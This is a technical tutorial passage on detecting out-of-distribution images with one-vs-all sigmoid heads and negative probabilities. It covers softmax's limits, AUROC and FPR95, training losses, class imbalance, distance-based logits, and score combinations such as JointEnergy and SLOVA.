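# One-vs-all classifiers and negative probabilities for detecting out-of-distribution images

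## Unknown images, softmax confidence and negative probabilities

Developers train an image classifier on labelled examples from a fixed list of classes, and it then assigns every picture it receives to one of those classes. A classifier of cats, dogs and cars will label a photograph of a teapot as one of the three, sometimes with very high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging pictures outside the training classes, such as the teapot, so that the system can withhold its answer or refer the picture to a person.

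Image classifiers usually divide a total probability of one among the classes. One approach to detecting unknown images instead gives each class its own yes-or-no output, called a head. Subtracting a head's probability from one gives a negative probability, the estimated chance that the image does not belong to that class. If every negative probability is high, the image is a candidate for rejection.

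### What counts as unknown

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to none of the classifier's training classes; images of the training classes are in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives the example of a car image for a classifier of animals. Its formal definition requires nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution to lie where the training distribution has practically none. Whether an image is OOD depends on the class of the object, regardless of picture quality, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, and a detector that rejects it has made an error.

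Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, one healthy and four diseased, and then tested it on cars, surface textures and flowers. Cars and textures are far-OOD, meaning they do not resemble the training classes. Flowers are near-OOD because they look much like leaves, and a detector that confuses the two would be of little use in an orchard.

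The line between near and far is partly convention. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content. They count pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. The 1,000 classes of the larger ImageNet set are too varied for that, so they sort its test datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them. This puts iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife and plant photographs, in the far group, whereas the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. A near-OOD figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset was used.

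### Softmax and the standard confidence score

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns all K logits together into probabilities:

softmax_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a confidence score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The detector accepts an image if its MSP clears a threshold and flags it otherwise. The score requires no retraining or extra data, and it remains the baseline for new detectors.

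MSP relies on a network spreading its probability across classes when none of them suits an image, but networks often fail to do this. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. MSP still turned out to be useful, and explaining how that is possible requires a way to measure detectors.

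### AUROC and FPR95

A detector produces a score, and its user chooses the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the score without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD image. Suppose four leaves score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two flowers score 0.90 and 0.40. The leaf has the higher score in six of the eight leaf-and-flower pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that OOD images tend to score higher than in-distribution ones, as Shah's flowers did under MSP, with an AUROC of 0.415.

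The noise experiment looks much less bad by this measure. MSP separated real digits from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher than the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes, although the scenes had an average MSP of 72%. So MSP can rank images well even when a score such as "91% confident" is badly wrong as a literal probability.

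FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. It is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold. If 95 of 100 leaves and 30 of 100 flowers are accepted, FPR95 is 0.30. A detector can do fairly well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. One that Shah tested had an AUROC of 0.826 on flowers but still accepted 85% of them at this threshold.

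Papers differ on which group they call "positive", and the choice changes what FPR95 measures. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treat in-distribution images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Taken literally, their convention makes FPR95 the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the sign of the score is flipped too.

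Neither measure depends on how rare unknown images are. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector flags 5% of familiar images by definition. If 10 pictures in 10,000 are unknown, it raises roughly 500 false alarms and correctly flags at most 10 unknown images. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because it depends on the base rate.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the theoretically best score for detecting OOD images from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The score is the probability density of OOD images at the given image, divided by the density of in-distribution images there. No other score catches more unknown images at the same rate of false alarms. An ordinary classifier estimates neither density, so MSP and negative probabilities are both stand-ins for this score.

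A method that detects OOD images well is also not necessarily good for other uses of an uncertainty score. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, first by how well they detected OOD images and then by how well they identified the classifier's avoidable error on familiar images. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near-OOD sets and 0.04 for far-OOD sets.

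### Why softmax has no "none of these"

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so with K classes the largest can never fall below 1/K. A three-class network gives some class at least 0.33 for any picture, even one that belongs to none of the three. The closest it can come to rejecting a picture is to give all three classes equal probability, but that is also the correct output for a picture that could equally well be any of them. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) attributes this problem to softmax measuring how likely a known class is relative to the other known classes. For an unknown image, softmax therefore gives the highest probability to the most similar class, however poor the similarity.

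Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator of the softmax formula and every term of the denominator by exp(c). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

The overall level of the logits may be what distinguishes a teapot from a cat. Suppose a picture has logits of −4 for cat, −9 for dog and −9 for car. All three are far below zero, and cat is only the least bad fit, but softmax gives it a probability of about 0.987. If every logit were 8 higher, at 4, −1 and −1, there would be solid positive evidence for cat, but softmax would give it the same probability.

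### One-vs-all heads and negative probabilities

A one-vs-all head turns its own logit into a probability without consulting the others, by means of the sigmoid function:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

The formula is the same as a softmax between z_k and a single rival whose logit is always zero. That fixed reference point makes the overall level count. Developers train the head for class k to give a high probability on images of class k and a low one on images of every other training class, with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The negative probability is then

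n_k = 1 − p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(z_k))

The table works out both pictures, on the assumption that the logits come from heads trained in this way.

| Picture and class | Logit | Softmax | Head probability p_k | Negative probability n_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, cat | −4 | 0.987 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| First picture, dog | −9 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| First picture, car | −9 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
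| Second picture, cat | 4 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Second picture, dog | −1 | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Second picture, car | −1 | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

For the first picture, all three negative probabilities are close to one. Subtracting softmax probabilities from one could never produce that pattern, because with three classes the results always sum to two, so the smallest cannot exceed two thirds. Separate heads don't have this limit, which is what Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) mean in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* when they say the design has a natural notion of "none of the above". Separate heads can also err in the other direction, when two of them give the same picture a high probability.

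The assumption about training matters because the standard softmax loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so training with it doesn't tie a logit of zero to even odds. Applying sigmoids to the logits of an existing softmax classifier gives numbers between zero and one, but their overall level may depend on incidental details of training.

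Even properly trained heads extrapolate when the image shows something outside the training classes, such as a teapot. The cat head was trained to separate cats from dogs and cars, so its output for a teapot depends on how that training generalizes. The teapot may therefore get a high negative probability for every class, but this is not guaranteed.

The energy score also keeps the overall level of the logits. It is the logarithm of their summed exponentials, log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), and the energy itself is the negative of this score. The score is −3.99 for the first picture and 4.01 for the second, so it keeps the difference of 8 that softmax removes. Shah describes this as preserving the information about logit size that normalisation discards. However, the energy score combines all the classes into a single number, while negative probabilities give a separate value for each class.

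The negative probabilities n_k are ordinary probabilities between zero and one, and "negative" refers to the answer "no". In physics, the same term means a probability below zero, an idea Paul Dirac brought into quantum mechanics in 1942.

### From a classification trick to a detector

One-vs-all classification is much older than its use on unknown images. Rifkin (2006) describes the method in *Multiclass Classification*, a set of lecture slides. You train one binary classifier per class, with that class as the positive examples and everything else as the negatives, then choose the class whose classifier gives the largest output. He remarks that the idea is so simple that many people invented it independently. When more elaborate schemes were popular, Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that one-vs-all is as accurate as any of them if the underlying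 binary classifiers are well tuned.

That literature assumed that every input belonged to some known class, so a unanimous "no" was a nuisance. In his slides, Rifkin discusses the objection that when no class has a probability above one half, every classifier may answer "no" and fail to identify the most likely class. He thought this a minor worry, confined to very hard problems and to particular loss functions. OOD detection uses the same unanimous "no", but the old objection still partly applies. A picture that is 40% likely to be a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a car belongs to a known class, but every accurate classifier should give it a probability below one half.

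Open-set recognition, the problem of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones, made rejection a goal in its own right. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* credits Walter Scheirer and colleagues with first defining the problem, in 2013. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) then applied a deep network with one-vs-all outputs to it, though for text. The network ends in one sigmoid per known topic. It rejects a document if every probability is below its topic's threshold, and otherwise picks the most probable topic.

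In one test, Shu and colleagues trained on 5 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested on all 20. With a plain threshold of 0.5, the sigmoids had a macro-F1 score of 75.9 out of 100, averaged over the known topics and the reject option. OpenMax, a rejection method from image recognition that builds on softmax, scored 35.7. On product reviews, the sigmoids scored 51.1 and OpenMax 41.6, but an older method based on support vector machines beat both with 55.7. Shu and colleagues expected their approach to work on images but did not test it on them.

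Others soon applied it to images. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) includes the DOC design among its candidate image detectors. In 2020 three papers revived the idea, each with a different architecture. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) attached a small separate network for each class to a shared image-feature extractor. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020), in *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification*, observed that deep-learning researchers had mostly abandoned one-vs-all training. They trained an entire network per class and multiplied its probability by that of an ordinary softmax classifier. Padhy and colleagues used the leanest design, K sigmoids on a single network, which takes no more computation than softmax to train or run.

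## Training one yes-or-no head per class

Changing the loss turns an ordinary softmax classifier into a one-vs-all classifier, and the network and its last layer can stay the same. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of negative examples, since each training image is a positive example for one head and a negative example for all the others.

### The loss

Each training step runs as follows.

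1. A backbone, meaning all of the network below its last layer, turns the image x into a list of numbers f(x), called features.
2. The last layer computes K logits, z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k, from a learned weight vector w_k and a learned bias b_k for each class.
3. K sigmoids turn the logits into probabilities, p_k = 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)).
4. The loss compares each p_k with a label y_k, which is 1 for the image's true class y and 0 for every other class.
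5. Gradient descent adjusts the last layer and the backbone to lower the loss.

The loss is a sum of K binary cross-entropies, one per head:

L = −log p_y − Σ_{j≠y} log(1 − p_j)

The first term penalises a low probability from the true class's head, and the remaining K − 1 terms penalise high probabilities from the other heads. Since 1 − p_j is the negative probability n_j, training directly rewards a high n_j for every class the image does not belong to.

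### What the gradient does

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the push on each logit. For the true class, −log p_y equals log(1 + exp(−z_y)), and its derivative with respect to z_y is p_y − 1. For a wrong class, −log(1 − p_j) equals log(1 + exp(z_j)), and its derivative is p_j. Both cases fit one formula:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to p_j. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) derives this gradient alongside the one for softmax, which has the same form with the softmax probability in place of p_k. Each one-vs-all gradient depends only on its own head's logit, whereas softmax probabilities sum to one, so the softmax gradients sum to zero and push the logits apart without changing their average.

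Suppose the two pictures from the previous section both show cats, and the classes are again cat, dog and car.

| Logits (cat, dog, car) | Softmax loss | Softmax gradients | One-vs-all loss | One-vs-all gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −9, −9 | 0.013 | −0.013, 0.007, 0.007 | 4.02 | −0.982, 0.0001, 0.0001 |
| 4, −1, −1 | 0.013 | −0.013, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.64 | −0.018, 0.269, 0.269 |

Softmax training changes the logits very little for either picture, because cat leads by 5 in both. One-vs-all training strongly raises the cat logit in the first picture, where it is far below zero. In the second, it mostly lowers the dog and car logits, although cat is already well ahead of them. The softmax loss is low whenever the correct logit leads by a wide enough gap, whereas one-vs-all training pushes each wrong logit down regardless of the other logits.

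Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, tested whether this difference appears in trained networks. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with initial biases that averaged from 0 to 10. When nothing in training pulled the biases towards zero, the softmax networks finished with biases close to their starting values. In the sigmoid networks, the final biases separated the scores of right classes from those of wrong ones, wherever the biases had started. This is direct evidence that the overall level of softmax logits can depend on where the biases happened to start.

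Li and colleagues also measured "uniform accuracy", which tests whether a single threshold for all images and classes separates right-class logits from wrong-class logits. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached a uniform accuracy of 34.5% with the softmax loss and 66.9% with the sigmoid loss. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 76.7% and 77.1%. A detector that applies one threshold to every image needs this consistency, but the test used only images from known classes.

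### One backbone or a network per class

The design that needs the least compute puts all the heads on one backbone. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) built such a system, called BinaryHeads, for magnified photographs of skin. Its backbone is an EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized image network, and each head is a single logistic unit. They trained it on seven kinds of skin lesion and held back an eighth kind, actinic keratosis, as the unknown disease. As in the shared design of Padhy and colleagues, the heads need almost no more compute than softmax.

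Because the heads share features, they interfere with one another during training. The gradient that reaches the features is the sum of (p_k − y_k)w_k over all classes, so an image of a melanoma changes the features that every other head relies on. Mohseni and colleagues warn that training can be difficult and that some runs may not converge to a good solution. They suggest trying GradNorm, which balances the gradients of several tasks trained together, but leave this for later work.

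Franchi and colleagues avoid the competition in OVNNI by giving each class its own network. Their score for class k also uses the output of a softmax network:

score_k = (one-vs-all probability of class k) × (softmax probability of class k)

The product of the softmax and one-vs-all probabilities is high only if both are high. If softmax gives a teapot a 0.987 probability of being a cat and the cat network gives it 0.018, the score is about 0.018. The softmax factor helps when two one-vs-all networks accept the same picture. If the cat and dog networks each output 0.9 but softmax gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, the scores are 0.72 for cat and 0.18 for dog. One minus this product is not a negative probability as defined here, because the product combines one head's estimate with a comparison between classes.

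OVNNI needs K + 1 networks, which is eleven for CIFAR-10 and 1,001 for ImageNet, and each one must process every image. Separate networks also cannot share learned features such as edges, fur or wheels. The design is practical for a handful of classes when computing time matters little. For more classes, a shared backbone is the realistic choice, and adding a softmax layer to it gives a version of OVNNI's product that needs less computation.

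### One positive to K − 1 negatives

Even when all classes are equally common, each head sees far more negatives than positives. With K = 1,000, the cat head sees 999 other images for every cat. A head that has learned this base rate and nothing else does best by giving every image a probability of 1/1,000. The corresponding logit is

log((1/1,000) / (999/1,000)) = log(1/999) ≈ −6.9

Networks usually start with biases of zero, which puts every head near a probability of 0.5. With 1,000 classes, the loss for one image is then about 1,000 × log 2, or 693. The gradients pushing the 999 wrong heads down total 499.5, while the gradient pushing the right head up is 0.5. The first training steps therefore go almost entirely into lowering the heads' probabilities, and they can badly disturb the backbone.

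Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, avoid this by starting each bias at the base-rate logit, −log((1 − π)/π) with π = 1/K. The loss then starts at about 7.9, and the total upward and downward pushes are equal, at 0.999 each. They also exempt these biases from weight decay, a standard penalty that would pull them back towards zero. The change takes a line or two of code, and there is little reason to omit it.

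Later experiments support the advice. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) uses a sigmoid loss to match images with captions in batches of about 8,000, where the base-rate logit would be near −9. Starting the bias at −10 instead of 0 raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.7% to 63.0%. With a smaller initial logit scale, the same change raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.0%. *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification* (2024) finds that sigmoid losses are more sensitive to the starting scheme than softmax losses are, and that normalised versions of the losses are less sensitive.

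Some methods also reweight the loss, because a good initialization doesn't change the ratio of positives to negatives. For each head, OVNNI weights positives and negatives by one minus their respective shares of the training images. With ten equally common classes, each positive gets a weight of 0.9 and each negative 0.1, so the two groups have equal total weight.

Reweighting changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that a fraction q of images that look like this one are cats, and that each positive counts w times as much as a negative. The cat head then minimises its expected loss at a logit of

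log(q/(1 − q)) + log w

so every logit moves up by log w. With K = 1,000 and w = 999, a head that knows only the base rate goes from −6.9 to 0, and its negative probability falls from 0.999 to 0.5. A threshold chosen for one weighting will therefore fail under another. Subtracting log w from the logits restores the original meaning, at least for heads that have learned the probabilities accurately.

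Unequal class sizes are a separate problem. In the BinaryHeads training set, 15,609 of about 26,400 images showed ordinary moles and only 184 showed vascular lesions. To compensate, Mohseni and colleagues used weighted sampling, which draws images of rare classes more often, and applied random rotations, crops and colour changes.

Cui and colleagues instead multiply the whole loss for an image by (1 − β)/(1 − β^n), where n is the number of training images in its class and β is a setting between 0 and 1. They reason that each additional image of a class adds less new information than the one before. At β = 0 all images count equally, and as β approaches 1 the weight approaches 1/n. The weight scales an image's one positive term and its K − 1 negative terms equally, so it doesn't correct the imbalance between them.

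Giving smaller classes more weight can also increase the error. Cui and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, so that some classes had many fewer images than others. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class ten times the size of the smallest, the best setting lowered the sigmoid classifier's error from 13.0% to 12.5%. On CIFAR-100, with the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest, a β of 0.9999 raised the error from 64.4% to 76.8%. Weights close to one over the class size seem to give too much influence to the few images in the smallest classes.

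*Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) derives a correction to the logits in place of a weight. For a class that makes up a share π_k of the training set, and a test set with equally common classes, the correction is

log π_k − log(1 − π_k) + log(K − 1)

Adding this term during training and leaving it out at test time lets the logit represent the evidence in the image separately from the class's frequency. The term is zero for a class with an average share, π_k = 1/K. With 1,000 classes, it is about −2.3 for a class with a tenth of that share.

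Unequal class sizes do not seem to hurt the sigmoid loss more than softmax. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest, Li and colleagues measured 52.9% accuracy with the sigmoid loss and 51.5% with softmax. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) reports an advantage for sigmoids in all six of its comparisons on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. It suggests that separate sigmoids limit the influence of large classes on small ones. This explanation is plausible, but a difference in accuracy cannot confirm it.

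### Training on the hardest negative

Most negatives are also easy, and reducing all their weights equally doesn't fix that. In an example from *OVANet* (Saito and Saenko, 2021), the useful boundary for the cat head lies between cats and dogs, which look alike. If turtles dominate the negatives, the boundary can settle halfway between cats and turtles, and the head then also accepts many unknown animals.

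The gradient formula shows how easy negatives can together outweigh hard ones. Suppose the cat head in a 1,000-class network gives dogs a probability of 0.27 and images of the other 998 classes 0.001 each. If all classes are equally common, the easy classes together contribute about 1.0 to the gradient, compared with 0.27 from dogs.

OVANet updates only two heads for each image, the true class's and that of the wrong class with the highest probability:

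L = −log p_y − min_{j≠y} log(1 − p_j)

The logarithm of 1 − p_j is lowest where p_j is highest, so the minimum selects the wrong class with the highest probability. If that class is dog for a picture of a cat, the picture trains the cat and dog heads but not the turtle head. If the dog head improves enough that another wrong class has a higher probability, that class's head is trained instead.

Saito and Saenko tested this on a task in which a network learns from labelled photographs and must then handle paintings, some of which show new classes. With 200 known classes, the system rejected 11.3% of the unknown images when the loss included all negatives and 74.4% when it included only the hardest negative. In a similar test on office objects with 10 known classes, the improvement was smaller, from 82.7% to 90.3%. This fits their explanation that more classes bring more useless negatives.

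AUROC rose only modestly in the 200-class test, from 0.661 to 0.676, so the scores ranked known and unknown images almost as badly as before. Hard-negative training had mainly moved the scores relative to OVANet's built-in cut-off. That is valuable for a system that has to work without threshold tuning, which was the aim, but it should help much less when the builder sets the threshold on held-out images.

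Hard-negative training also changes what the heads estimate. The cat head trains mostly on negatives that it has trouble distinguishing from cats, so its output no longer reflects how common cats are among all images. Its negative probability is closer to the probability that an image shows a cat lookalike rather than a cat, given that it shows one or the other.

### Adding a softmax loss to protect accuracy

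OVANet keeps a softmax classifier on the same backbone to pick the class, then uses the matching one-vs-all head to decide whether to accept it. Saito and Saenko saw a large drop in performance when they trained without the softmax classifier. They attribute it to the one-vs-all loss, which trains each head only to separate one class from the rest and so does too little to teach the backbone to distinguish the known classes from one another. However, their loss includes only one of the wrong classes for each image, so this may not apply to a loss summed over all classes.

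Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, raise a similar concern about the full sum, particularly with many classes. The class with the highest probability decides the label, but no term in the one-vs-all loss compares two classes directly. They therefore mix in a second loss that does:

L = β × L_OVA + (1 − β) × L_reg

L_OVA is the summed one-vs-all loss. L_reg is −log q_y, where

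q_k = exp(z_k) / (1 + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

This is a softmax with an additional "unknown" class whose logit is always zero. That class adds 1 to the denominator, which keeps the overall level of the logits from cancelling. The gradient of the combined loss is β(p_k − y_k) + (1 − β)(q_k − y_k), so each logit's update depends partly on its own value and partly on the other logits. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.95 on the CIFAR sets and 0.8 on a set of 200 ImageNet classes. They note that an ordinary softmax loss works about as well for L_reg, but the version with an unknown class is easier to extend to outlier data.

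The table gives their classification accuracy in per cent. All the networks use distance-based logits, which the next part explains. ResNet-18 and WideResNet are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, and DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer design. For DeiT-S, the researchers trained only the last layer, on top of a network that others had already trained on ImageNet.

| Training classes and network | Softmax loss | One-vs-all loss | Hybrid loss |
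|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.08 | 95.10 | 95.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.02 | 78.00 | 78.60 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.66 | 80.29 | 79.84 |
| 500 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 79.83 | 79.27 | 79.65 |
| 500 ImageNet classes, DeiT-S | 86.19 | 85.58 | 86.13 |

With 500 classes, one-vs-all training lowers the score by about 0.6 points, and the hybrid makes up most of that loss. The CIFAR results follow no clear pattern, and the hybrid was the worst of the three with the WideResNet. Differences this small could be partly due to random variation between training runs.

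The hybrid improved DeiT-S's accuracy by only half a point, but it also made the model better at flagging its own mistakes on familiar images, which is a stronger argument for using it. Cheng and colleagues measured this by having the classifier label a growing share of the images, starting with those it was most confident about, and averaging its error rate across those shares. The average was 6.9% with the one-vs-all loss and 3.4% with the hybrid, though the hybrid's AUROC for unknown images was slightly lower.

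Other experiments suggest that the summed sigmoid loss need not reduce accuracy when used with ordinary logits. Cui and colleagues found a slightly lower error with sigmoids than with softmax on the balanced CIFAR sets, at 6.4% against 6.6% for ten classes and 28.4% against 29.1% for a hundred. *SIDE* (2025), a method for making image classifiers easier to interpret, replaces softmax with sigmoids and reports faster convergence and better accuracy in its first stage of training. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found sigmoids 0.4 to 0.6 points more accurate on three networks. However, they started from networks that had already had 90 rounds of training, so they didn't test the sigmoid loss on training 1,000 heads from scratch. Padhy and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with the sigmoid loss and got about the same accuracy as with softmax.

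A sensible approach is to train first with the plain summed loss and base-rate biases, then compare the model's accuracy with that of a softmax model, and add a softmax term if the softmax model is more accurate.

### Logits that measure distance

An ordinary logit, w_k · f(x) + b_k, keeps growing as the features move further in the direction of w_k. An image whose features lie far from those of every training image can therefore get a very high logit. Padhy and colleagues tried replacing this logit with a negative distance. The last layer stores a centre w_k for each class, and the logit is z_k = −d_k, where d_k = ‖f(x) − w_k‖ is the straight-line distance from the features to that centre.

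A distance is never below zero, so this logit is never above zero and its sigmoid never exceeds 0.5. Padhy and colleagues double the sigmoid to fill the range from 0 to 1:

p_k = 2 / (1 + exp(d_k))

Their published equation has a sign error. With exp(−d_k) in the denominator, p_k would rise from 1 towards 2 with distance, whereas they describe a probability that is 1 at the centre. With exp(d_k) instead, p_k is 1 at a distance of 0, about 0.54 at 1, 0.09 at 3 and 0.01 at 5. The negative probability simplifies to n_k = tanh(d_k/2), which is 0 at the centre and approaches 1 far away.

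Using distances to class centres does not help if they are then passed through a softmax. In a two-dimensional example with ten classes, Padhy and colleagues found that softmax over distances gave the same confidence across regions that extend to infinity, because it depends only on the relative distances to the centres. With one-vs-all outputs, confidence was highest around the training data and decreased with distance from it.

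The design could not match the accuracy of softmax on ImageNet. Padhy and colleagues suspect the large number of classes. They trained on batches of 4,096 images, which gives each of the 1,000 classes about four images on average, so the centres would move based on very few examples. With random sampling, some 17 classes would be missing from a typical batch. The design also detected unknown CIFAR images less well than ordinary one-vs-all logits did.

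Small samples per class may not be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also used distances, and doubling their batch from 64 to 128 images, which doubled the examples per class, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about one point. The missing bias is another possible cause. A distance-based head can express a base rate of 1/1,000 only by keeping its centre about 7.6 units from the features of typical images, whereas an ordinary head can do it by lowering b_k.

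Cheng and colleagues restore that freedom with a learned threshold τ_k for each class:

z_k = −ξ(‖f(x) − μ_k‖² − τ_k)

Here μ_k is the class centre and ξ is a fixed scale. The logit is positive when the squared distance is less than τ_k, so each head accepts points inside a ball around its centre, and the ordinary sigmoid works without doubling. They add a small penalty on the distance between each training image and its class centre, which keeps the classes compact. When starting from a pretrained network, they place each centre at the average of its class's features and set τ_k to twice the average squared distance from it. They found good starting values essential with DeiT-S. This version is probably the one to start with for distance-based logits over hundreds of classes.

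### Signs of bad training

A head that answers no to everything is easy to miss, because with 1,000 classes it is right 99.9% of the time. The total loss is a better check. If every head outputs the base rate, the unweighted loss for K classes is close to log K + 1, or about 3.3 for 10 classes and 7.9 for 1,000. A model whose loss stays near this value has learned only how common the classes are. A single failed head hardly affects the total, but comparing each head's average probability on held-out images of its own class with its average on other images can expose it. Heads for rare classes are the most likely to fail. Classification accuracy can be high even when all the probabilities are tiny, since the right class may still have the highest one, but the detector will reject nearly every image.

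Detecting a loss of accuracy requires a softmax model with the same backbone and training schedule for comparison. If the gap widens as classes are added, that suggests the problems Cheng and colleagues describe, and the hybrid loss is worth trying. If the model uses distance-based logits, switching back to ordinary ones is a quick way to check whether that choice is the cause.

The gradient p_k − y_k vanishes only where the head is already right. A cat head with a logit of −10 on a picture of a cat, for example, still gets almost the largest possible gradient. This limits a warning from Cheng and colleagues that sigmoids saturate more easily than softmax, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1 to be informative, and that gradients then vanish. Rounding can cause errors in practice, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its logit passes about 17, and the loss for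 a wrong class then contains the logarithm of zero. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

The same rounding affects the finished detector. Below a logit of about −17, a negative probability rounds to exactly 1, so two images with logits of −20 and −40 get the same value and no threshold can separate them. Storing the logits alongside the probabilities preserves the difference.

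## Combining the negative probabilities into one score and a threshold

A one-vs-all network gives K negative probabilities for each image. To decide whether the image is out-of-distribution, a detector combines them into one score and compares it with a threshold. The candidate formulas for this score give similar results on most images and differ mainly on those that two heads accept at once.

We can compare them on three images, with logits listed in the order cat, dog, car. Image A clearly shows a cat (4, −5, −6). Image B could show a cat or a dog (3, 2.5, −6). Image C shows something unknown (−4, −9, −9).

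### The lowest negative probability

The simplest score is the lowest of the K negative probabilities, min n_k, which is high only when all K are high. Shah uses it on the apple leaves. Padhy and colleagues measure confidence by the highest sigmoid output, which equals one minus this score. The sigmoid always increases with the logit, so ranking images from lowest to highest min n_k gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest maximum logit.

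The scores are 0.018 for A, 0.047 for B and 0.982 for C. Each score comes from only one head, so B's would still be 0.047 if its dog logit were −9 instead of 2.5.

### The product of all negative probabilities

Multiplying the negative probabilities brings in every head:

n_1 × n_2 × … × n_K

If the heads' answers are independent, the product of their negative probabilities is the probability that the image belongs to none of the classes. For B it is 0.047 × 0.076 × 0.998, or about 0.004. That is lower than A's 0.018, so the product makes the ambiguous picture look more familiar than the clear picture of a cat.

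In *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) derived an equivalent score, JointEnergy, in a different way. JointEnergy is the sum of log(1 + exp(z_k)) over all classes. Since n_k = 1/(1 + exp(z_k)), each term equals −log n_k, and the sum is minus the logarithm of the product. They interpret it as a joint likelihood under all the labels at once, which is odd when there are 80 labels, because a photograph is unlikely to show all of them. A simpler interpretation is that a low score means that every head rejects the image.

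The product score, JointEnergy, was designed for photographs that can have several labels, where a cat and a dog in one picture are two separate reasons to call it familiar. It has a clear advantage over the highest logit on such photographs. On a network trained on MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object, JointEnergy had an FPR95 of 33.5%, compared with 43.5% for the highest logit. On two other multi-label sets, the figures were 41.0% against 45.1% and 49.0% against 56.5%.

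Adding the logits works badly, with an FPR95 of 95.5% on MS-COCO. This is probably because logits of −5 and −15 both mean that a class is very unlikely, yet they differ by 10 in the sum, which is more than a confident positive prediction typically adds. The function log(1 + exp(z)) avoids this because it is close to zero for both.

### SLOVA's "this class and no other"

When each picture has exactly one correct label, two confident heads are a sign of trouble. Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022), in *SLOVA*, whose title stands for Single Label One-Vs-All, therefore multiply a class's probability by the negative probabilities of all the other classes:

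s_k = p_k × Π_{j≠k} n_j

The confidence is the largest s_k. It is high only if one head accepts the image and all the others reject it. For A, the cat value is 0.982 × 0.993 × 0.998, or about 0.97. For B it is 0.953 × 0.076 × 0.998, or about 0.07, because the dog head also accepts the image. For C it is about 0.02.

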